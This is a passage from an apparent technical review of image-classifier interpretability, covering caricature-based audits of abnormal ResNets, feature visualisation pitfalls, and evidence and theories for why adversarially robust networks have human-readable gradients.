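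Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, set the easier task of telling only whether visualisations of an abnormal network look different from those of normal ones. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50s with 12 normal ones that differed from each other only in their random seeds. They tested caricatures, which are images synthesised to maximise the dot product between their activations in a layer and those of a given photograph. For each abnormal network, they measured the average perceptual distance between its caricatures and those of the normal networks, and divided it by the average distance among the normal ones. They counted a network as detected if its ratio was higher than that of every normal network.

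| Type of abnormal network | Networks | Detected with caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise, adversarial examples or stylised images | 10 | 10 |
| Backdoor (planted trigger) | 6 | 6 |
| Trained with the class number printed on some images | 4 | 1 |
| Trained on images with blurred faces | 1 | 0 |
| Trained without one of the classes | 3 | 0 |

The ten networks in the first row are the least interesting, because most of them also had visibly lower accuracy, which is easier to measure. The six backdoors barely changed accuracy, so detecting all of them is more impressive, though three affected 30% to 50% of the training images.

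In a second test, Denain and Steinhardt checked whether the caricatures could help find the cause of a difference, as well as detect it. If so, the caricatures should differ most on the images that trigger the abnormal behaviour. They measured how often a triggering image had a higher ratio than an ordinary one, which would be 50% by chance. For the six backdoors, the figure was between 37% and 60% in the three earliest layers they tested, and between 69% and 93% in the last. Denain and Steinhardt argue that failing either test is stronger evidence than passing it, because they designed both to be easy. The results do not apply directly to images synthesised for a single unit, since a caricature starts from a photograph.

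### Activation and recognisability

When several runs give different images, the one with the highest activation may not be the clearest, even though choosing by activation seems objective. In their brain-encoding study, Bladon and Bent ran the ascent from five random starts for each of seven brain regions. All five images for the face area had some facial features, in different arrangements, but the image with the highest predicted response did not show the clearest face. They put the clearest face into their published grid in place of one of the original results. They disclose this in the caption, but it makes the grid less useful as a sample of what a typical run produces.

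The warning may also apply to Casper and colleagues' results. They made 100 images per method and showed people the ten that best met the objective, which may not have been the ten easiest to recognise.

Aiming for a lower activation doesn't solve the problem. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthetic images activated channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs. When they stopped gradient ascent once the activation matched that of the photographs, the images had much less contrast and hardly any meaningful features.

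An image can also activate its target strongly without being specific to it. Bladon and Bent's image for V3, an early visual area, had a predicted response of 0.179 there but 0.251 in the neighbouring area V4. Someone who saw only the first number might attribute the image's pattern to V3, even though the predicted response is stronger in V4.

### Testing an interpretation

An interpretation of a unit needs a test that it could fail, and the following procedure provides one.

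1. Run the ascent from at least five random starts and keep all the images. If one is to serve as the main illustration, state how it was chosen and show the others next to it.
2. Record how strongly each image activates the other units in the layer, to see whether it is specific to the target.
3. Ask someone who doesn't know the class or the expected answer to describe the images. Knowing the answer makes it much easier to see.
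4. Place photographs alongside, including some from around the 99th and 95th percentiles of activation as well as the most extreme ones. If the description fits only the extremes, say so.
5. Turn the description into a prediction about new images, and choose images on which rival descriptions disagree. For the supposed aeroplane detector, these would be empty skies and aeroplanes in a hangar.
6. Write down the expected order of activations before running the network, then measure them. Edited pairs are especially informative, such as the same photograph with and without the aeroplane.

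The last two steps take only a forward pass per image, which is far less computation than the synthesis. For a new visualisation method, it also makes sense to run Geirhos and colleagues' comparison with photographs and to try the method on a network with a planted flaw.

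## Reading the raw gradients of robust networks

The procedures described so far leave the network unchanged and modify the gradient, the image or the objective until the result is readable. Adversarial training changes the network instead, and researchers then look at the network's gradient with almost no processing.

### The gradient at a photograph

Tsipras and colleagues compared standard and robust networks on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "crab" and "insect". They used a small convolutional network for the digits and residual networks for the photographs. For each dataset, they trained one robust network against an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε (an ℓ∞ limit), and another against an attacker whose change to the whole image can have an ℓ2 norm of at most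 ε. The table gives these limits for pixel values between 0 and 1, along with the larger limits used in a second experiment.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit in training | ℓ∞ limit in second experiment | ℓ2 limit in training | ℓ2 limit in second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

They computed each gradient with one backward pass from the loss for the correct label to the pixels of a test image. For photographs, they then clipped the gradient at three standard deviations and rescaled it, as mentioned in the first section. For digits, they showed positive values in blue and negative values in red.

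For example, if the gradient has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a value of 0.08 becomes 0.03 and appears at full brightness, while a value of 0 appears mid-grey. The same steps apply to both kinds of network, so the difference between them can't come from the display.

Tsipras and colleagues found the contrast between visible outlines and noise described in the first section. They show ten randomly chosen images in addition to the examples in the main text, so they did not just pick the best ones. But they judged the pictures by eye and called their experiments "only exploratory".

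Their use of the loss gradient may exaggerate the contrast. This gradient nearly vanishes on images that a network classifies with confidence, and rescaling then amplifies the remaining noise. This may affect standard networks more if they are more confident. It can't fully explain the contrast, though, because later experiments with logit gradients found a similar one.

### Following the gradient a long way

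In the second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues started from a test image and used projected gradient descent to find the image with the highest loss within the larger limits. On Restricted ImageNet, these limits were 40 to 50 times those used in training. A change with a norm of 40 is easy to see, because it alters each value in a 224 × 224 colour image by about 0.1 on average.

The procedure changes an image only to make its correct label less likely, and nothing in it favours natural images. With the standard networks, the altered image looked like the original with noise on top, but with the robust networks it often looked like a member of another class. Blending the original image with the altered one also gave plausible intermediate pictures.

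This is unregularised synthesis, the procedure that gave unrecognisable images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The experiment supports a broader claim than the gradient pictures do. A single gradient could look like the object just because it is strong at the object's edges, but strong edges would not explain how following the gradient for many steps produces features of a different animal.

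### Visualising and inverting robust representations

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to hidden units. They trained ResNet-50s on Restricted ImageNet and the full ImageNet against seven-step attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 3. They then studied the representation R(x), the activations in the layer just before the logits.

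To visualise coordinate i of the representation, they maximised

R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ

over the change δ, starting from a photograph, noise or a plain grey image x₀. They took 200 gradient steps of size 1 and used no penalty, blurring, random transformations or Fourier scaling. Formally, δ could have a norm of up to 1,000, but two 224 × 224 colour images can be at most 388 apart, so this limit had no effect.

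With a robust network, increasing a given coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images. The photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly also contained the pattern, which is some evidence that the pattern reflects the network's behaviour on real images. With a standard network, the coordinate was just as easy to increase, but the image often still looked like the starting image or became filled with abstract texture.

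Stopping early adds a feature to a photograph without replacing its content. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes or red limbs to pictures of animals by stopping when the chosen coordinate became larger than all the others.

They also inverted representations. Given a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, they looked for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

which makes the source's representation match the target's. After 10,000 steps on a robust network, the source had turned into something like the target, with the same main features but not the same details. On a standard network, it usually still looked like the source, even though the two representations were nearly identical. Inversion of the robust network also worked for photographs of classes that it had never seen and for structured random patterns, so its representation is not limited to features of the training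 classes.

A plot in the same paper quantifies this difference. The horizontal axis is the maximum allowed norm of δ, and the vertical axis is the smallest distance to the target's representation that the optimiser could reach, divided by the norm of that representation. For the standard network, the curve drops quickly, so a small change to the source is enough to imitate the target's representation. For the robust network, the distance stays large until the allowed norm is far above the limit of 3 used in training.

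A representation with a single coordinate illustrates the two curves. If the coordinate is 50(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are now pixel values, changing the image from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49) raises the coordinate from 0 to 1. If the coordinate is x₁ − x₂, the same rise requires changing the image to something like (1, 0), which looks very different.

Adversarial training directly requires the network to resist changes of norm 3, so the plot is surprising only well beyond 3. The plot shows that a large change is necessary, but concluding that the change must also be meaningful requires the inverted images, which Engstrom and colleagues again judged by eye.

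### Whether standard networks stay unreadable

Engstrom and colleagues also make the stronger claim that features in the representation layer of standard networks are "scarcely human-recognizeable" even with regularisation. They reproduce images of GoogLeNet's final layer from *Feature Visualization*, which reported that the units there do not seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. They also show images for the first four coordinates of a standard VGG16, synthesised with random shifts and rotations.

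This was a reasonable summary in 2019, but the evidence was limited, and the networks compared differed in architecture as well as training. Methods have also improved since. Other classifiers recognised most of the images that Fel and colleagues made with MACO for large standard networks, and CLIP recognised the class images that Görgün and colleagues made with VITAL about as often as real photographs.

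So visualisations of standard networks can now be recognisable, though the VITAL paper reports that the method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. VITAL matches the activations of chosen photographs, adds total variation and L2 penalties, and hides the parts of the image that received little gradient. A recognisable image from VITAL is therefore weaker evidence about what the gradient contains than one from plain ascent on a robust network.

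Better pictures may not refute the other part of the claim, which concerns the units. If a unit responds to unrelated things, an accurate picture of it should be confusing. Engstrom and colleagues also did not test directions found by sparse autoencoders, which might have been clearer.

The most direct evidence on readability is the two-photograph experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, in which synthetic images were more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for a standard one. Three years earlier, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on robustness, had treated the idea that robust networks are easier to understand as unconfirmed, and the experiment supports that idea for one pair of networks.

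### Generating images with one robust classifier

If following the gradient of a robust network adds features of a class, a classifier can double as an image generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, tested this with a ResNet-50 and almost no tuning. To make an image of class y, they solved

x = arg min of L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

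where L is the loss for label y and x₀ is a random starting image. For ImageNet they used ε = 40 and 60 steps of size 1. They drew x₀ from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training photographs of class y, computed at a quarter of the full resolution. The starting image is therefore a blurry pattern with typical colours and a rough layout for the class, so some information about natural images enters here without coming from the classifier.

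They measured the results with the Inception Score, which is high when another classifier, Inception, is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. They compared their scores with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

| Dataset | Real photographs | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |

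The robust classifier had a better Inception score than BigGAN on ImageNet, but its FID was much worse (36.0 against 7.4, where lower means closer to real photographs). Santurkar and colleagues argue convincingly that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on networks other than the one they were made for, so Inception may assign them high confidence for the wrong reason. The FID is probably the fairer measure of realism here. Still, the classifier produced recognisable images of its classes despite an accuracy of only 45% on ImageNet.

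The same procedure can fill in missing parts of a photograph, turn a sketch into a picture or sharpen a small image. For sharpening, it scored slightly higher than ordinary interpolation on a standard measure of reconstruction accuracy (21.53 versus 21.30 decibels).

Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, then changed photographs of one animal to raise the score of the other. When the attacks used in training had an ℓ2 limit, this added or removed stripes. With an ℓ∞ limit, turning zebras into horses did not work as expected, because the network seemed to associate horses with blue sky. This failure is more useful for interpretation than the successes because the altered photographs revealed a shortcut in the data, even though the network was robust. Readable gradients therefore do not guarantee that a network uses sensible features, and the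 features it uses can depend on the kind of attack used in training.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used the gradients of a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, a stronger generator, and got better images than with a standard classifier given the same random seed and class label. As with the learned priors discussed earlier, it is hard to tell which details of an image come from the classifier and which come from the diffusion model.

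### Testing whether gradients mark the features a network uses

None of this shows that the largest values in a robust network's gradient mark the pixels that matter most. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with DiffROAR, a variant of the remove-and-retrain test. It works as follows:

1. Train a standard or robust network, and rank the pixels of every image by the absolute value of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
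2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set the other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images with the same treatment.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

A random ranking scores about zero. If new networks reach 60% accuracy with the top pixels and 70% with the bottom ones, the score is −10 points, and the gradient has ranked the less informative pixels first.

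Shah and colleagues ran the test on four image datasets and averaged five runs for each setting. For standard residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For simpler standard networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing the gradients did no better than a random ranking for most values of k.

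The robust networks' scores were much higher and mostly positive, and training with a larger ε raised them further. Loss gradients gave similar results. Ranking pixels by signed instead of absolute values did not work for either kind of network, presumably because pixels with large negative derivatives are also important.

These results have the same weaknesses as the retraining tests described earlier. The new networks may not use the same features as the original, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and the shape of the visible area can affect accuracy. Shape may matter here because the gradients of robust networks tend to form more coherent regions.

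To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the right answer is known. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless pattern of lines. The digit is on top in half of the images. Both standard and robust networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless block hardly ever changed their predictions.

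The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient also marks places where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained a standard network on images with the digit always on top. Its gradient highlighted only the digit, which fits the explanation well.

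Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. In one version, each input has ten numbers, all zero except for a +1 or −1 at a random position among the first five. The sign gives the class. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a solution that separates the classes by the largest possible margin and has a gradient of equal size at all of the first five positions and zero at the other five. The theorem doesn't show that training always finds this solution, but the standard networks they trained on these data behaved this way.

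Two simple scores show how leakage relates to robustness:

S₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

S₂ = 2 Σᵢ [ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.5)], summed over the same five positions

S₁ and S₂ both equal 1 when the input has +1 at the second position, and both classify every input correctly. The gradient of S₁ is 1 at all five positions, but the gradient of S₂ is 2 at the second position and 0 elsewhere. If an attacker lowers every number by 0.35, S₁ drops to −0.75 and gives the wrong class, while S₂ drops to 0.3 and still gives the right one. When Shah and colleagues trained networks against attacks of this size, the gradient highlighted only the informative position.

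The gradient of S₁ is correct, since raising any of the five numbers would raise the score, just as drawing part of a digit in the empty block of a BlockMNIST image might. But it shows what could be added to the input to raise the score, and someone reading a saliency map usually wants to know which parts of the input the network used. These two kinds of information were much more alike for the robust networks in these experiments.

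### Readable gradients and human categories

Tsipras and colleagues called the gradients of robust networks "human-aligned". In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers also categorise images as people do. They used an image generator to create 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For instance, one classifier labelled an image "lion" and the other labelled it "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

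On images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each network agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be 50%, because every answer a person gives agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so the gap makes the networks look worse than they are. The experiment does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, although one could have been.

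Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time on average, well below the 81% of the time that participants agreed with each other. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. Reznik and colleagues did not test standard networks, so their results do not show whether robust training brings categories closer to human ones.

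Adversarial training controls how a network behaves near its training photographs, and many of these images were probably far from any of those photographs. A network's gradient can follow the outline of a lion in an ordinary photograph even if the network makes strange decisions about unusual images.

### Comparing the two approaches

| | Processed gradients of a standard network | Raw gradients of a robust network |
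|---|---|---|
| Choices when making the picture | Smoothing, penalties, transformations, image parameterisation or reference photographs | Clipping for display; starting image, distance and number of steps for synthesis |
| Choices in training | None | Type and size of attack, number of attack steps |
| Main computing cost | For each picture | Once, in training |
| Accuracy of the classifier | Unchanged | Usually lower |
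| Where assumptions about images enter | In the picture | In the network's weights |
| What the picture describes | The original network | A new network |

A robust network needs less tuning at viewing time, but someone still has to choose the attack to train it against, and the horse and zebra experiment shows that this choice can affect what the pictures contain. The exact size of the attack seems less critical, since Santurkar and colleagues found that doubling ε on CIFAR-10 made almost no difference to their results. Yosinski and colleagues' random search for good settings on a standard network took much more work, though MACO has narrowed this gap because it has no penalty weight to tune.

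Robust training with a seven-step attack takes about eight forward and backward passes per training step instead of one. For an ImageNet network trained for 110 rounds through 1.28 million images, that is almost a billion extra passes, enough to make about 385,000 images with the 2,560-step recipe from *Feature Visualization*. The robust networks that Reznik and colleagues studied used three-step attacks, which would cut the extra passes by more than half. Researchers who only want to study a robust network can download one, so the extra computation matters mainly to those who need a robust version of their own classifier.

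The loss of accuracy has shrunk but is still substantial. Engstrom and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 classified 57.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard one. More recently, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from a public leaderboard with standard ones. The 30 robust ImageNet networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard networks of the same architecture, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The ten most robust averaged 77.9%, whereas the best standard model reached 91.0%. The true average loss may be somewhat larger than 8.5 points, because Bunzel took some of the standard accuracies from an older training recipe that newer ones have improved on.

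Swin-L, a transformer with almost 200 million weights, was the best of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to create their images. It classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack. That is far better than the ResNet-50 from 2019, but Swin-L is also much larger and was trained against a different kind of attack.

Training with a smaller ε lowers accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Tsipras and colleagues had an accuracy of 92.2%. Training against attacks of up to 2/255 per pixel value reduced this to 89.6%, and attacks of up to 8/255 reduced it to 79.6%. *MAGIC* (2022) therefore uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a small ε, which keeps a high accuracy and still has structured gradients. But Shah and colleagues' scores rose with ε, so a smaller ε probably also gives gradients that mark the important pixels less reliably.

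Some loss may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it is for an artificial dataset, on which any classifier that gets 99% of ordinary inputs right can get at most 19% right under attack. The same may not be true of photographs, since people can recognise objects despite small changes.

The most important difference may be that adversarial training applies the image prior to the network itself rather than to the picture of its gradient. The small network from the first section has gradient (5, 1) at (2, 0.5). Smoothing this to (3, 3) might make a neater picture, but it would imply that raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, when the true increase is 0.1. If training instead produced a network whose gradient really is (3, 3), the same picture would be correct. Adversarial training also expresses an assumption about images, that small changes to the pixels should not matter.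 The network's outputs then reflect that assumption, so its raw gradient can be both readable and faithful.

This advantage applies fully only to the raw gradient. Synthesising images with a robust network still involves choices, such as Santurkar and colleagues' blurry starting images, and the result can still misrepresent how the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that reliable visualisation may require networks with some structure built in. Adversarial training is one way to impose a constraint, but it would be worth checking whether it is enough by applying their test, which compares the paths of synthetic images and photographs through the layers.

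### A robust network is a different network

Suppose a hospital already uses a standard classifier and wants to know why it flagged a certain scan. Training a robust network on the same data and reading its gradient would not answer that question. That gradient, though readable, would explain only the robust network, which has different weights and may reach the same answer in a different way.

Standard and robust networks will often also give different answers. The accuracies of Engstrom and colleagues' two ImageNet networks imply that the standard one is right and the robust one wrong on at least 18% of the test images. Even when the two kinds of network make almost identical predictions, as they did on BlockMNIST, their gradients can highlight different parts of the image.

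Reading a robust network's gradient in place of a standard network's is most misleading when the standard network relies on faint patterns that people can't see. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, so the robust network's gradient would tend to omit what an auditor needs to find. The auditor could then see a clean picture of a lung and wrongly trust a standard classifier that responds to the texture left by a particular scanner.

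A robust network can still provide hypotheses about the data. If its gradient shows that blue sky helps to distinguish horses from zebras, the standard network may have learned the same shortcut. Testing this takes a few forward passes through the standard network on photographs of horses with the sky replaced. Developers who have not yet chosen a network to deploy can also deploy the robust one, accept its lower accuracy, and read the gradients of the network that makes the decisions.

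## Why robust networks have readable gradients

Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes to the pixels. People ignore these changes too, so Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the network ends up relying on features people can see, which would explain the readable gradients they had found. Other researchers have since proposed more specific explanations, and they disagree about what the training removes.

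### Weak and strong features

The artificial dataset used for the accuracy limit in the previous section makes the idea precise. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two types of feature. The one strong feature equals y with 95% probability and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses its sign is about 99.9% accurate. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y and cut the accuracy to about 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

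Adversarial training produces the second classifier. In a linear classifier, a weight w on a weak feature adds 0.03w to the correct label's score on average, but the attacker can use it to subtract 0.06w. The same weight on the strong feature adds 0.9w, and the attacker can still subtract only 0.06w. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero.

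The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector. The averaging classifier's gradient is 0.0001 at every weak feature and zero at the strong one, while the robust classifier's gradient is nonzero only at the strong feature. If the features were pixels whose means were positive or negative in no visible pattern, the averaging classifier's gradient would look like static, even though every nonzero entry would correctly mark a useful feature.

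This model explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains how the gradient looks. The most accurate classifier for these data uses both types of feature. The gradient of the difference between its two logits is 0.06 at each weak feature and 2.94 at the strong one, so the strong feature would stand out clearly in a picture. In photographs, though, a strong feature such as an ear covers many pixels, so each pixel has a smaller share of the gradient and noise could hide the feature more easily.

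Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, but adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained the standard way on only the pixels most correlated with the label was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. With limited data, some pixels correlate with the label by chance, and standard training uses those too. So part of a noisy gradient may come from patterns that are useless on new images.

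### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether standard image networks rely on real patterns that people cannot see. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

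| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Some of the accuracy in the second row could come from visible features, because the alterations may add faint traces of them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a reply by Gabriel Goh, who found that these traces account for a small amount of the accuracy. The last row is more convincing because the fixed rule gives all dogs the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible dog would misclassify real dogs.

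At least some patterns in adversarial changes therefore help classify new images. Attacks build these changes from the loss gradient, so this is good evidence that some of the gradient's apparent noise is informative. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks use such patterns, people "cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human-meaningful and faithful". They say methods that impose priors on explanations, including SmoothGrad and *Feature Visualization*, hide these patterns.

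They also offer a small theory of why robust training changes the gradient's direction. In it, two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the best classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. If μ is (1, 0.1) and the two inputs are independent with variances of 1 and 0.01, the gradient is (1, 10), at 79° to the line between the class means. The second input differs little between the classes but is very reliable, so the classifier depends on it heavily. Robust training makes the classifier act as if both variances were larger. If they rise to 1.19 and 0.14, values that fit the theory's formula, the gradient becomes (0.84, 0.73) and the angle shrinks to 35°. The robust gradient looks more like the visible difference between the classes because the classifier now relies less on a reliable but fragile input.

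The conclusion that explanations cannot be both meaningful and faithful may be too strong. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many imperceptible patterns are entangled with visible ones, so features that respond to the imperceptible patterns may be easier to interpret than adversarial changes suggest. A readable picture of such a feature would not be wrong, though it would leave out the imperceptible part.

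Some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet50 and gave the altered images to four other networks that differed from it only in their random seeds. If the other networks' average prediction also changed, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If it hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. Many of the successful weak attacks used bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data.

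The two types also behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but examples designed not to fool other networks kept it only 4% of the time. Bugs were most common among very small changes, and an input gradient describes the effect of such changes, so much of the noise may be specific to one set of weights. Comparing the gradients of several independently trained networks would help separate these quirks from shared patterns.

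Adversarial training protected against both types. Removing imperceptible patterns from the data was much less effective. Ilyas and colleagues had built a "robust" dataset from the features of a robust network, and reported that standard training on it produced a fairly robust classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, accuracy under attacks of up to 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the dataset still contained imperceptible patterns.

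### Distance to the decision boundary

Another explanation is purely geometric. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of z · x. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary, where the classification changes, is

|x · z| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image and the gradient z. For the image (3, 4), a gradient along (1, 0) puts the boundary at a distance of 3. A gradient along (3, 4) puts it at 5, the largest distance possible. Moving the boundary away from an image therefore forces the gradient to look more like the image. Etmann and colleagues call the corresponding quantity for a network its alignment.

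For a ReLU network without biases, the same formula holds for the difference between the top two logits, as long as the network is linear all the way to the boundary. Biases weaken the link. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) gives a related bound in which the distance is at most the image's norm plus a term for the biases.

Etmann and colleagues made networks more robust by penalizing the size of the loss gradient, using a different penalty strength for each network. On both ImageNet and handwritten digits, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary, although it levelled off for digits. Across individual images, alignment and estimated distance were strongly correlated for digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. The geometry may explain the trend across networks, but not why one photograph has a more readable gradient than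 another.

Alignment is also an imperfect measure of readability. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, including an irrelevant background, would get the highest possible score. Subtracting a constant from every pixel can change the score without changing how the gradient looks.

### Robustness without adversarial examples

If robustness itself makes gradients readable, other ways to make a network robust should have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f with its average output over noisy copies of the input:

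f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

This averaging makes it possible to prove, with high probability, that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance of an image. Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with added noise (σ = 0.5). They then made changes to photographs, with a norm of up to 40, to raise the average logit of another class, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies.

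The altered photographs took on features of the new class, much as they do with adversarially trained networks. The ascent tended to produce a single object when σ was 1 and features scattered across the image when σ was 0.25. Images synthesised from random starting points often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

Kaur and colleagues' result is useful evidence that readable gradients do not depend on adversarial training, but they judged the images by eye. They also followed the same gradient that SmoothGrad computes, applied to logits. Their standard network was trained without noise and its gradients were not averaged, so the comparison doesn't show how much noise training and averaging each contributed. They do not settle the cause, but *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes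 one, deriving a gradient-alignment objective that is implicit in training with Gaussian noise.

However, robustness alone does not guarantee a readable gradient. Adding the ripple from the first section, with a height of 0.001, to a robust network's loss can change the slope by 10 while raising the worst-case loss by at most 0.001. The network would be almost exactly as robust as before, but its gradient would be useless. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, states that robust gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks in training depend on them. But a full explanation must show why training tends to produce smooth, readable gradients when robustness also allows unreadable ones.

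### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) comes closest to explaining why robust networks have readable gradients. It assumes that natural images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small change to an image can move it along this surface or off it, and the gradient has a component for each kind of change.

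For example, suppose that in every real image two neighbouring pixels have equal values. The manifold is then the line x₁ = x₂. A gradient of (3, 1) is the sum of (2, 2), which lies along the line, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part accounts for 2 of the gradient's squared length of 10, or 20%. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, this share equals the squared change in output caused by the off-manifold part of the noise divided by the squared change caused by all of the noise. So if a network is robust to off-manifold noise, its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

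The example also shows why training might favour such gradients. Linear scores with gradients (3, 1) and (2, 2) are identical on every real image, because 3a + a equals 2a + 2a, so standard training does not favour either. Penalising the squared length of the gradient favours (2, 2), whose squared length is 8 instead of 10. Reducing the off-manifold part of the gradient does not lower accuracy, but reducing the rest eventually does. Srinivas and colleagues use this to argue, but do not prove, that robust training makes deep networks robust off the manifold.

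They also distinguish the signal in an image, such as a bird, from a distractor, such as a background that is independent of the class. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, is zero on the distractor. This result requires some pixels to carry no information about the class, and many datasets have no such pixels. For example, if birds usually appear against the sky, the sky is part of the signal.

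Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with several methods and many levels of robustness. They used an autoencoder to estimate the manifold, then added noise along it or perpendicular to it. Networks with little or no robust training responded more to the perpendicular noise. With more robust training, the response to perpendicular noise fell, while the response to noise along the manifold stayed about the same. With still more robust training, the response to noise along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

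One study measured readability by comparing each gradient with the direction that, according to a diffusion model, would make the image more probable for its class. The comparison used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that agrees well with human judgements of photographs. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined, and the gradients of the most robust networks were again hard to recognise.

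The measure has two weaknesses. A diffusion model's gradient also reflects the background, which the ideal classifier's gradient should leave out, and LPIPS relies on the activations of AlexNet, a standard network. Still, the peak appeared with all three training methods that Srinivas and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, and their example gradients show the same pattern.

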